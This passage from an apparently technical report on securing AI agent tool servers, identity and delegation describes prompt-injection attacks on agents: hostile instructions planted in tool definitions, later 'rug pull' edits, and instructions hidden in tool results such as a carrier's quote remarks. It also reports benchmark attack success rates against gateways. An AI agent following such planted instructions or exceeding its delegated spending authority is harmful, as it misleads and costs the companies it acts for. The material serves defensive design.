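Suppose the quote company's definition was harmless when firm A approved it. The company later adds an optional field for notes and the false claim that carriers need the buyer's price list. This changes the definition's digest, so the host withholds the tool and shows the purchasing manager the new sentences. The manager must decide whether a shipping company needs to know what firm A pays for hinges, which is easier than spotting the same sentences in a full definition. But honest developers also edit their definitions often, so consent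 fatigue is a risk too.

Pinning doesn't catch hostile text that was there from the start, because the host stores it as part of the approved version. It also doesn't cover tool results, so a carrier can still put instructions in the remarks beside its price.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues say MCP-Scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs, can pin trusted tools, and they describe it as a check to run before deployment. A remote tool definition can change after deployment, so the host still needs to compare definitions at every load.

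### Changed behaviour behind unchanged text

A server can also change what it does without changing its definitions. The quote company could start selling the shipment details it receives, and every digest would still match.

Chen and colleagues propose ProbeID, which tests a tool's behaviour directly. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a range of valid test inputs and records the outputs, leaving out parts that always vary, such as timestamps. Later it secretly picks some of the same inputs at random, sends them again and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones.

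The number of tests needed to detect a change in a tool depends on the share of inputs the change affects. Suppose a tool always gives the same answer to the same input, and a change affects a share *p* of the inputs. The chance that *m* random tests all miss the change is then (1 − *p*)^*m*. A 95% chance of detecting the change requires 29 tests if it affects one input in ten, and 299 if it affects one in a hundred. Tools whose answers vary need more tests, because some differences are normal.

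In a test with ten altered tools and 32 random inputs per check, ProbeID accepted eight of the tools in 0.6% of checks. It accepted the other two every time, because none of the recorded inputs triggered the changed behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 77 unaltered tools. When Chen and colleagues added ProbeID to a working agent, altered tools affected 9 of 16 tasks, down from 15.

The method would suit firm A's servers poorly. Shipping prices change often, so a different answer wouldn't necessarily indicate a problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect theft that leaves the answers unchanged, so a server that returned correct quotes while selling firm A's data would pass every test. Testing supplier B's ordering tool could place real orders unless supplier B provided a test mode.

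### ETDI and proposed registry reforms

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that combines signatures with pinning. The name stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. A provider signs each definition, which includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The host then handles it as follows:

- If the signature is invalid, it rejects the tool.
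- If the tool is new, or has a higher version number than before, it asks the user for approval.
- If the version number is the same but the digest has changed, it records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older than the approved one, it allows, warns about or blocks the tool, depending on company policy.

The signature lets the host check that the definitions came from the quote company, which a digest alone can't show. If an intruder alters the definitions but doesn't have the company's signing key, the host rejects them without asking the purchasing manager to decide.

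Bhatt and colleagues say ETDI counters tool poisoning, by which they mean a tool impersonating a trusted one. ETDI makes impersonation much harder, but it doesn't prevent the quote company from writing hostile instructions into its own tool's definition and signing them.

ETDI also offers incomplete protection against rug pulls. In the paper's example, the operator of a wallpaper tool changes its code to upload financial documents but keeps the old version number. If the definition also stayed the same, its signature and digest would still be valid. ETDI addresses this by including a digest of the API contract, a formal description of the requests and replies that the service behind the tool uses, so that a change to the contract would require fresh approval. But the operator can still do something different with the data without changing the contract.

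ETDI would work only if both tool providers and hosts adopted it. Providers would have to keep their signing keys safe, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that hosts must design approval requests carefully to keep them usable.

Kraishan instead proposes that the registry store every version of a server's tool definitions and publish the differences in machine-readable form. Hosts could then warn users about a change, and researchers could look for hostile edits across all servers. A remote server could still send firm A a definition that differs from the published one, so the host would have to compare the two.

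Kraishan also wants the registry to treat a move to a new hostname as a major change that requires fresh consent. The consent request wouldn't show whether the move was a migration or a takeover, but it would give firm A a reason to phone the quote company. Such moves are much rarer than edits to descriptions, so users might read the requests. An attack through a hosting company wouldn't trigger a request, because the server's address can stay the same, as it did when GitGuardian's researchers gained control of servers at Smithery.

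Until the registry changes, Kraishan suggests that hosts record a server's hostname and package digests when they first see them and report any later difference. This protects a user whose first connection was to the genuine server.

### Sandboxing local servers

A sandbox limits the damage a local server can do, whatever its publisher intended. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that confines the programs behind MCP servers. Zhou and Zhang note that such confinement can cover actions that checks on tool calls may miss. For example, a program can copy passwords at startup without making a tool call, but a sandbox can still keep it from reading the files that hold them.

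Kaspersky's test server, which searched for login keys and cloud credentials, would have found much less if a sandbox had limited it to one project folder. A sandbox probably would not have stopped the `postmark-mcp` attack, because that server needed access to customers' emails and to Postmark's service in order to work, and the added line made blind copies through the normal sending process.

A sandbox on firm A's computers cannot contain code that runs on the quote company's machines. Firm A can control only what its agent sends to a remote server and what the agent does with the reply.

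### Filtering calls at a gateway

A gateway sits between a company's agents and its tool servers. It can hide tools that the company hasn't approved, block particular calls and keep a record of the rest. Some systems also check where the data in a call came from. One of them, Zhou and Zhang's ToolFence, applies rules about the source of sensitive values. Such a rule could stop firm A's agent from sending supplier B's prices to the quote server, even if the model had followed a hostile instruction. The rule works only if the software can recognise the prices in the outgoing call.

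*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways in their default settings. Four put the definitions of all available tools into the model's context. The other three let the model search for tools and loaded only those it found. With GPT-5.4, attacks through tools or the data they returned succeeded on average 47.2% of the time with the full list and 30.9% with search. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks either way (87.2% and 85.1%).

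Almost all of this difference came from attacks placed in tools, because a hostile definition can't influence a model that never loads it. The search method did little against hostile text in returned data, so it would protect firm A better against a poisoned tool its agent didn't need than against hostile text in a carrier's remark.

With the older GPT-5.1, the three search gateways looked even safer: attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time instead of 60.5%. But the agents completed only 47.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.3% with the full list. With one gateway, Enkrypt, they completed 23.3%, so many attacks probably failed because the agents could do very little. Each result comes from a single run, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the gateways' filters block legitimate calls. Firm A would need that figure before letting a filter stop its orders automatically.

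A gateway can also become a target, since it connects to many servers and may hold the credentials for all of them. OX Security found that people with ordinary accounts could run commands in several products, including LiteLLM, one of the seven.

### Which attacks the defences cover

Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 defence products with 49 kinds of attack. They credit 11 of the products with some protection against tool poisoning. Only two cover the flaw in mcp-remote that let a server run commands on the user's machine, one covers the interception of messages between client and server, and none covers hostile messages between agents. They conclude that developers tend to put defences where tools are easy to inspect, even if another part of the system could prevent the attack more reliably.

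The researchers didn't test the products, so these figures describe what each product is in a position to detect or block. Cisco's scanner counts as covering tool poisoning, although its offline rules missed most of the malicious sessions in the separate test. The paper is also inconsistent about ToolHive, a product for managing tool servers. ToolHive covers none of the registry attacks in the detailed comparison but 100% of them in the summary. The finding that coverage is uneven is more believable than the individual percentages.

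The table below sorts the main defences by attack route, assuming that each defence works as designed and that a review happens only once.

| Defence | Impostor server | Hostile text in the first definition | Definition changed later | Hostile text in a result | Harmful new release of a local server | Remote server changes behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry name check | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
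| Review or curated list | Limits | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| Signature and attestation | Limits | Does not address | Limits | Does not address | Limits | Does not address |
| Package and dependency pinning | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Does not address | Stops | Does not address |
| Definition pinning | Does not address | Does not address | Stops | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
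| Repeated behaviour tests | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Limits |
| Sandbox around a local server | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Limits | Does not address |
| Gateway with rules for calls | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not address | Limits |

"Stops" holds only until someone approves the new definition or installs the new release. A gateway doesn't protect against a harmful local release, because the program can act without receiving a call. It can limit the harm from a remote server by restricting what the agent sends, and this is the most important control for firm A's quote server. The quote company needs only the weight, the size and the two addresses to quote for the hinges, so firm A's gateway can refuse to send anything else.

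## Proving which agent is calling

None of firm A's precautions help supplier B, which receives an order for 2,000 hinges over the internet and has to work out who sent it. The sender claims to be firm A's purchasing agent. Before supplier B can check that claim, it has to decide what it wants to know, because "which agent is this?" can have several correct answers.

### Five things an identity can name

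| What it names | In firm A's purchase | What supplier B still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained model that chooses the tool calls | Which of the model's many users is calling |
| The software | The purchasing program, with its instructions and tools | Who is running this copy |
| The running instance | The copy that sent this request, on one particular machine | Whether anyone asked it to buy hinges |
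| The operator | Firm A | Which of firm A's agents is calling |
| The principal | Firm A | Which agent is calling, and who runs it |

The logistics company operates the second agent, which arranges the delivery, but the agent's principal is firm A. Even if supplier B were certain that the logistics company had sent a request, it would not know whether firm A wants the goods collected.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar division and warns that mixing up the levels leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. Two companies that use the same model share a model identity, even if their agents behave differently. One agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. The configuration can also change while the model stays the same, and Otsuka and colleagues think most weaknesses in agent identity arise there.

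Supplier B needs to identify the principal, the operator or the agent instance, depending on the purpose. It sends the invoice to the principal. If an agent repeats the same order every ten seconds, supplier B needs to reach the operator, who can stop it. If only one of firm A's twenty agents is misbehaving, supplier B has to tell the instances apart or block them all.

### How shared passwords hide the agent

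The easiest way to connect the purchasing agent is for the purchasing manager to give it their password for supplier B's website. Supplier B then sees only the manager logging in. *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. If firm A later disputes an order, supplier B's log doesn't show whether the manager or the agent placed it. The paper describes this uncertainty as especially harmful in payments and health care, where nobody should be able to deny their actions afterwards.

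An agent that logs in as its user gets all of the user's permissions, however narrow its task. Kalyanasundaram points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that the company then can't give the agent less access than the user has. The same thing happens, even without a shared password, when an agent runs under the user's account on their own computer.

Many companies instead use an API key, a long secret that a program sends with each request. A key proves only that the sender has a copy of it. NIST warns that keys are often unprotected in configuration files and logs, where other people and programs can find them. If three of firm A's agents share a key, supplier B can't tell them apart or block one without blocking the others. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% give agents their own identities.

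NIST's specialists want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. A company can arrange this for its own agents with existing standards. An online shop has a harder task, because it doesn't control its customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent using a customer's password from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage. NIST's specialists expect people to keep sharing passwords with agents until such credentials are as easy to use as a password.

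### A web address as an identity

Nobody verifies the client name in an MCP request, so Supplier B can use it for statistics or to work around a bug in a particular client, but not to decide who may place orders.

A Client ID Metadata Document replaces the claimed name with a web address that the client's publisher controls. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, designed it for programs that need to log in at a service with which they have no existing relationship. If firm A uses one, the login runs as follows:

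1. Firm A publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file contains the agent's name, the addresses to which login replies may go and, preferably, a public key.
2. The agent starts a login at supplier B's authorisation server and gives the file's address as its identifier.
3. The server fetches the file and checks that the identifier in it matches the address exactly. If the address redirects elsewhere, the server doesn't follow.
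4. The server shows the purchasing manager which website the agent belongs to and asks for consent.
5. The server sends its reply only to an address listed in the file.
6. The agent requests an access token. If the file contains a public key for this purpose, the agent signs the request and the server checks the signature.

The Model Context Protocol requires authorisation servers to check an agent's identifier and reply address against the file hosted at the agent's web address, so whoever controls that web address vouches for the agent.

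The signature in step 6 is important because the file is public and anyone can give its address. Without a key, only the restriction on reply addresses keeps an impostor from receiving a token. That restriction is weak for a program on a user's computer, which often receives the reply on the same machine. Another program there could give the same address and collect the reply. Parecki and Smith recommend signatures for every client that can keep a key secret, but they also allow clients without a key.

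A file of this kind often identifies a product rather than one company's agent. If firm A had bought its purchasing agent from a software company, hundreds of furniture makers might share the software company's file. Supplier B would then identify firm A as the customer by the manager's login, not by the agent's identifier.

The agent's identity also depends on firm A keeping control of the address. If firm A lets its domain expire, the next owner can publish a new file with a new key and take over the agent's identity. If firm A moves the file to a different address, supplier B's server will treat it as a new agent, and the manager may have to consent again.

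Parecki and Smith suggest that a server could show an extra warning to the first 100 users of an unfamiliar client, or check the age of the client's domain. These measures may catch a hastily built impostor, but they also put a small company with a new agent at a disadvantage. Supplier B could instead register its regular customers' addresses in advance, a practice Parecki and Smith expect to be common among businesses.

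The method is already in use, although its standard is still a draft. The November 2025 revision of MCP recommended it (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and so does the July 2026 revision, with a reference to version 00 of the draft. Parecki and Smith published version 03 on 2 November 2026, and it expires on 6 May 2027 unless they replace it. Model Context Protocol plans to require version 03 in its next revision for all programs that use the method.

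### Credentials for running programs

Workload credentials identify a running instance. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for them. When the purchasing agent starts, it asks an identity service in firm A's systems for a credential. The service checks facts about the running program, such as which machine it is on and which container (an isolated environment for one program) it runs in. If these match firm A's records, the service issues a short-lived certificate or signed token. Other programs check the credential against the service's public key.

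Here, Firm A's own systems confirm the agent's identity, and nobody has to store a permanent password with it. The credential also distinguishes one copy of the agent from the others. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature way to authenticate agents, but note that it "authenticates the container and not the content". If somebody rewrites the agent's instructions without changing anything the service checks, the agent still gets its credential.

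The method works most easily inside one company. Across companies, supplier B would have to decide whether to trust firm A's identity service, obtain its public key and repeat this for every other customer. Kalyanasundaram also notes that a workload credential shows which service is calling, but not on whose behalf or with what consent. He would add a form of delegation, using a second token that names both the user and the agent.

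The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has a working group called WIMSE that extends workload credentials to programs spread over several systems. In the design Kalyanasundaram describes, the agent sends an identity token with a proof token. The agent makes the proof token with its private key, so a thief who copies only the identity token can't use it. NIST lists WIMSE among the emerging standards. A separate proposal to the group, AIMS, applies these ideas to AI agents, but in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that its security sections were still unfinished.

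### Signed web requests

Websites have long tried to recognise automated visitors by the name a program declares or by its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Anyone can copy a name. IP addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them out, so an address may be weak evidence of who is using it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), proposes that automated programs sign their requests instead. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing the proposal.

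The signature works like this:

1. Firm A publishes its agent's public key at a standard address on its website.
2. The agent signs a request to supplier B. The signature covers supplier B's domain, the address of firm A's website, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. Supplier B fetches the key from firm A's website, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, supplier B can link the request to firm A's website and apply its own rules, such as a limit on requests per minute.

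As with a metadata document, whoever controls the website vouches for the key. Firm A could use one file for both purposes, because supplier B can also fetch the key from a Client ID Metadata Document. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether supplier B should accept the order.

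The compulsory parts of the signature don't include the page requested or the content of the request. Suppose the agent signs a stock enquiry with only these parts, and an outsider finds the signature in a log. Until the signature expired, the outsider could attach it to an order for 20,000 hinges and it would be valid. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a purchase. The outsider would still need firm A's access token if supplier B asked for one, so supplier B should never accept the signature alone as permission to buy.

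An agent can prevent this misuse by also signing the page address and a digest of the content. Meunier and Major don't require a digest because most automated programs only read pages, and calculating one would delay data that they could otherwise send at once. That is reasonable for a search engine, but supplier B should require the digest for orders. It can also ask for a single-use number so that nobody can send the same order twice.

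If a key is stolen, firm A can remove it from its website, but supplier B will go on accepting it until its saved copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The protocol gives firm A no way to warn supplier B sooner.

By design, the signature does not identify the principal. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to individual people, because websites could use them to track a person. So a shop would learn which company runs a shopping agent but not which customer sent it. The shop also can't conclude anything from a missing signature, since most requests from people and programs have none.

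The working group published version 00 of its draft on 1 September 2026, replacing an earlier draft by individuals. The new draft expires on 5 March 2027 and is not yet a standard.

The payment company Visa announced a related system, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature for shopping agents, but Visa approves the agents and publishes their keys. A shop that accepts the signature therefore relies on Visa's judgement as well as the key. The agent can also send signed information about the customer and the payment, which fills part of the gap that Web Bot Auth leaves.

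### Signed agent cards

A recent revision of A2A added signatures to agent cards, where agents list their skills. When firm A's purchasing agent looks for a delivery agent, it can check that the logistics company signed that agent's card and that nobody has changed it since.

Signing an agent's card prevents false claims about the agent's skills only if the signer has tested those skills. A dishonest company can sign a false description of its own agent, just as a malicious publisher can sign a harmful tool server. Kalyanasundaram says signing prevents a malicious agent from claiming skills it doesn't have, while Otsuka and colleagues are more cautious and say only that it protects the card's integrity.

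A card also does little to identify a caller. The cards are public, so an impostor can download the logistics company's card and send it to supplier B. Supplier B still needs proof that the sender holds a key belonging to the agent the card describes.

### IDs for individual instances

Supplier B can use a key to recognize a returning agent, but it may also want to know whether anyone has tested the agent and whom to call if it goes wrong. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and his co-authors proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3, and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it.

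The information linked to an AI system's ID could include safety certifications, a contact who can shut the system down, and a lead for investigators after an incident. Chan and his co-authors compare this with aircraft, where an ID identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. They think IDs are most useful where an AI system can have a large effect, such as by making payments or contacting people.

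For supplier B, such an ID would connect the instance that sent an order to people who could answer for it. But an impostor could copy the ID, so the agent would also have to prove its identity with a key. Much of the information would come from the company that deploys the agent, which has an interest in making the agent look safe. A certificate from an independent tester would be more convincing than the company's own description.

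### What a valid key leaves open

The next table shows which levels supplier B can identify with the main mechanisms, assuming every check succeeds and nobody has stolen a key.

| Mechanism | Model | Software | Instance | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in an MCP request | No | Claimed only | No | No | No |
| Client ID Metadata Document with a key | No | Yes | No | If it publishes the file | No |
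| Workload credential | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web Bot Auth signature | No | If each agent has its own key | No | If it publishes the key | No |

None of these checks identifies the model. If firm A switched to a cheaper model that followed hostile instructions more often, supplier B's checks would give the same results as before.

A valid signature shows only that the sender held the key. Suppose supplier B receives a correctly signed order for 20,000 hinges, to be delivered to an unfamiliar warehouse. The signature would be valid whether a thief had stolen the key, someone had altered the agent's instructions or replaced its model, or the genuine agent had followed a malicious instruction in a carrier's quote.

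Better handling of keys helps only with theft. NIST's specialists recommend credentials that expire quickly and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the agent proves with each request that it holds a private key linked to its access token. A thief who has copied only the token can't use it. Kalyanasundaram suggests matching the strength of the credential to the risk. An agent that only summarises documents might use a simple secret, while one that moves money would sign with a private key and need a person's approval for sensitive steps.

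An unaltered agent can also behave differently from one day to the next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model may give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Supplier B therefore needs rules about the order itself, such as phoning firm A before sending an unusually large order to a new address.

### What hardware attestation adds

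Attestation is evidence about the software on a machine. In hardware attestation, the evidence comes from a chip with a secret key built in by its manufacturer. When the machine loads the agent's software, it calculates digests of the code, and the chip signs them. Supplier B checks the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the digests with the expected ones. The manufacturer vouches for the chip, but firm A or an independent reviewer has to vouch for the expected digests.

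This would let supplier B detect altered software even if the agent still had its genuine key. The chip can also store the agent's own key so that nobody can copy it to another machine. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run many copies of it at once. They argue that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

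Matching digests show that the agent is running the expected code, not that the code is safe. Every legitimate update changes the digests, so supplier B would need a new list each time. The chip also can attest only to the machine it is in. If firm A's host sends its text to a model on a developer's servers, attestation of firm A's machine doesn't show which model replies. The developer would have to provide attestation for its own servers too, including a digest of the model's weights.

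The digests could cover the instructions that firm A gave the agent at the start, but not the text that the agent reads later. A carrier's hostile remark arrives after the chip has signed the digests, and the model may follow it even though every digest is correct.

Attestation is also easier to arrange on some systems than on others. NIST's specialists report that many people expect cloud systems to be more secure because they can use attestation hardware, but that agents on people's own computers will remain common. If firm A's purchasing agent runs on the manager's laptop, supplier B may have to rely on an ordinary key that other programs on the laptop can copy.

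## Passing limited authority from person to agent to agent

Suppose supplier B has checked a signature and knows that firm A's purchasing agent sent the order for 2,000 hinges. It still doesn't know whether the purchasing manager allowed the agent to spend €5,000 or €500, or whether that permission ended last week. Supplier B needs evidence of what the manager delegated and, if the purchasing agent has handed part of the job to another agent, evidence of that delegation too.

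### One step, from the manager to the agent

OAuth handles a single step well. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a purchasing agent with no permission at supplier B gets it like this:

1. The agent's client sends supplier B's tool server a request without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a file that names the authorisation server it trusts.
2. The client generates a random secret and opens the authorisation server's login page in the manager's browser. It sends a digest of the secret, the address of supplier B's tool server and the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes.
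3. The manager logs in and approves, and the authorisation server returns a code through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and reveals the secret to prove that it started the login. A thief who intercepted the code doesn't know the secret, so the code is useless to them.
5. The client repeats its first request, this time with the token.

The client should start with a narrow scope, such as checking stock. If the agent then tries to place an order, the server refuses and identifies the missing scope, and the client can ask the manager for it. Dissanayaka approves of this because permission widens only when an operation requires it. But the permission doesn't narrow again. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should request their earlier scopes together with the new one, so that the agent keeps permissions it still needs. The agent's authority therefore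 tends to grow during a long task.

A scope also usually covers a broad category of action, such as placing orders, without specifying an amount. OAuth has an extension for requesting permission for one specific transaction, but it isn't one of the standards MCP's authorisation rules are based on. Supplier B would have to enforce the €5,000 limit in its own software.

Another extension, token exchange, lets a program swap a user's token for a new one that names both the user and the program acting for them. Supplier B could then see that the agent placed the order and that the manager had authorised it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) says the new token has no record of the original chain of authority, but *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) says token exchange can express such chains. The standard has an optional field for the acting party, which can also list earlier ones,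 so whether a token records the chain depends on whether the authorisation server fills in that field.

### When a server uses someone else's authority

The shipping-quote server has to get prices from carriers. The easiest way to log in at a carrier would be to forward the token it received from firm A's agent. MCP forbids this, but Kraishan's corrected scan results suggest that about one server in 200 does it.

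If a carrier accepted the forwarded token, the request would seem to come from firm A. The carrier would log firm A as the sender instead of the quote company, and any limit it had set on the quote company's requests might not apply. The carrier would also hold a working token belonging to firm A, which a dishonest employee of the carrier could try at other services that trust the same authorisation server.

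MCP's main protection is the rule that a server may accept only tokens meant for it. The client names the intended server when it requests a token, and the authorisation server records that name in the token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a tool server that calls another service must obtain a separate token from that service's authorisation server. Some authorisation servers don't record the recipient, which leaves the protection incomplete, but clients must still name it.

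A tool server can become a confused deputy without forwarding a token. Model Context Protocol describes this risk for servers that connect many clients to another company's service under a shared identifier. When the manager first approves the connection, the service may store a cookie in the manager's browser. An attacker can then register their own client with the tool server and send the manager a link that starts a new login. Because the identifier is the same and the cookie is still there, the service skips the consent page. The tool server sends the resulting login code to the attacker, who can now use the manager's account.

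Every token in this attack has the right recipient, so checking recipients doesn't help. The tool server has to get the user's consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the user to the other service. Its consent page must show the client's name and the address that will receive the login reply.

Clients face a related risk because they may deal with dozens of authorisation servers. If one of them is hostile, it may trick the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. The July revision requires clients to compare the issuer named in a login reply with the one they expected, but it only advises authorisation servers to include that name. If a server neither includes it nor has announced that it will, the client may go ahead without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future revision.

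The revision also binds a client's own credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* explains that if a tool server moves to a different authorisation server, its clients must register again. Without this rule, an intruder who took over supplier B's tool server could direct clients to a fake authorisation server and collect their existing credentials.

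### Why a second agent makes it harder

Because of the rule against forwarding tokens, the carrier receives a token that belongs to the quote company, so it can't tell from the token that firm A is behind the request. This matters for an order, though hardly for a price enquiry.

Suppose the logistics company's agent needs pallets for the hinges and can get them from supplier B. The purchasing agent needs to authorize it to place one order for up to €800 on firm A's account. If the purchasing agent hands over its own token, the logistics agent can spend the full €5,000, and supplier B can't tell the two agents apart.

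Prakash points out that in OAuth only the authorisation server can narrow a token. The purchasing agent would therefore have to ask supplier B's authorisation server for a narrower one, and that server would have to be available and support such requests. The three companies also have no common login system, so supplier B has no reason to accept a token from the logistics company's authorisation server unless they have arranged it in advance. Such arrangements are practical between long-standing partners, but much less so when an agent has only just found the delivery company.

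A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens for Agents carries the identities of the user and the agent through a series of services. According to Prakash, it works only within one trust domain, such as a single company's systems. It also doesn't narrow authority along the way.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that a token's fixed contents are also a problem, because agents may take actions that nobody listed when the user gave consent, and circumstances may change after the token is issued. They propose storing delegations as links in a graph of users, agents and resources, and having software check the graph at every request. A link can have conditions, such as allowing an agent to read an employee's email only from inside the company network. This suits an organisation that controls all the resources in the graph, but Firm A, supplier B and the logistics company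 would first have to agree who runs the graph and who may change it.

### Letting the company's login system decide

In an ordinary OAuth login, the employee grants access directly to the agent. Ngiam, writing for the vendor MintMCP, explains that the employer's login system often isn't involved, so it can't control the grant. With hundreds of employees and dozens of tool servers, nobody at the company has a full list of what agents may do.

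Enterprise-managed authorisation, an optional extension to MCP, gives that decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which its staff already log in. If firm A and supplier B both used it, it would work as follows:

1. The purchasing manager logs in to the host through firm A's identity provider.
2. When the agent needs supplier B's server, the host asks the identity provider for access instead of asking the manager.
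3. The identity provider applies the rules that firm A's administrator has set, and issues a signed statement about the manager, called an identity assertion grant.
4. Supplier B's authorisation server checks the statement and issues its own access token.

On 18 June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable. The MCP maintainers named Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity provider Okta as adopters. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, Claude supports the extension with servers from companies such as Atlassian, Figma and Slack, and Okta was the only identity provider available at launch. The underlying grant is still a draft standard.

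The extension gives firm A one place to allow or withdraw access, and spares the manager a series of consent pages. It helps less between companies, because supplier B has to accept statements from firm A's identity provider. A large software company can arrange this with its business customers, but a hinge supplier may not find it worthwhile. The four steps also end when the purchasing agent receives its own token, so they don't help it pass €800 of its authority to the logistics company's agent.

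Supplier B must also match the person in the statement to an existing customer account. The Model Context Protocol recommends matching by a permanent user identifier, with the email address as a fallback for older accounts. If firm A gave a former employee's email address to someone new, a careless match could give that person access to the former employee's account.

### Tokens that can only become narrower

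Attenuated tokens let an agent narrow its authority without asking anyone. Macaroons, a well-known design from 2014, use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text and returns a short code. Nobody can calculate the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

Supplier B chooses a secret key *k* and gives each token an identifier, id. It calculates the first code from these:

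*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, id)

Whoever holds the token can then add a restriction *r*. The last code serves as the key for the next one:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

A token contains only the identifier, the list of restrictions and the latest code. Supplier B has given firm A a token for firm A's customer account. When the manager approves the purchase, firm A's software adds the first restriction, *r*₀, which limits the token to orders of up to €5,000 at supplier B for one day. The software gives the new token to the purchasing agent. The agent adds *r*₁, which limits it to one order of up to €800, and sends the new token to the logistics company's agent.

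| Holder | Restrictions in the token | Code in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's own system | None | *s*₀ |
| Purchasing agent | Supplier B, €5,000, one day | *s*₁ |
| Logistics company's agent | Supplier B, €5,000, one day; one order, €800 | *s*₂ |

When the logistics company's agent orders pallets, supplier B starts from *k* and recalculates every code in turn. If the last one matches the code in the token, nobody has altered the list. Supplier B then checks that the order meets every restriction.

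The logistics company's agent can't delete the €800 limit, because the shorter list requires the code *s*₁, and the agent has only *s*₂, from which it can't compute *s*₁. If it changes €800 to €8,000, the code no longer matches. It can add a restriction that allows up to €10,000, but supplier B still applies the other limits, so the order can't exceed €800. Supplier B must also refuse any token with a restriction it doesn't understand, because ignoring the restriction might let the order break a limit that firm A had set.

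The codes don't track spending. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent €4,600 on hinges before the pallet order for €800 arrives. Each order is within its own limit, but together they come to €5,400. Supplier B can notice this only if it keeps a running total for the identifier that both tokens share. It also needs a record of used tokens to enforce the one-order limit. If the manager had allowed €5,000 across several suppliers, none of them could see the total.

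Prakash stresses another weakness of HMAC. Supplier B needs the secret key to check a token, and anyone with that key can also create one. This does little harm while supplier B is the only company that accepts the token. If ten suppliers shared the key, each could forge orders to the other nine. Even with one supplier, the token is poor evidence in a dispute, since supplier B could have made it.

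### Signed chains of delegation

Digital signatures avoid the shared key, because supplier B needs only a public key to check them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and seven co-authors, extends OAuth and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect, with credentials for agents. Its aim, as quoted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is to let people delegate to agents and restrict them while maintaining "clear chains of accountability". Because the design builds on OAuth, companies can keep much of their existing login software.

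Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol uses a new kind of token for delegation in several steps. The token's first block contains the original permission, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations, which is three by default. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the next agent's name, narrower permissions and a reason for the delegation. Supplier B checks all the signatures and refuses the token if any block widens the authority granted before it. The last agent can add a block that records the result and the cost, but this is only the agent's own account.

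Prakash measured the protocol's overhead on a single Apple computer. Checking a token for one step took 0.05 milliseconds in Rust and 0.19 milliseconds in Python. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%, to a task of about 2.75 seconds.

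The calculations took little time in these tests, but the client and server ran on the same machine, so the figures leave out most of the delay between companies. Supplier B would have to fetch firm A's public key over the internet unless it had a saved copy, and that request could easily take longer than all the signature checks. Prakash acknowledges the lack of production data and lists a comparison with a real OAuth system as future work.

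The Agent Identity Protocol also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, while ordinary signed tokens rejected 400. The test repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each, so the result is closer to six successful checks than to 600. One of the two kinds that ordinary tokens missed was a delegation with no stated reason. The protocol rejects an empty reason, but a dishonest agent could write a false one.

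The spending limit is again a ceiling for each token. Prakash leaves the running total to the software that runs the agents.

### Approving one exact order

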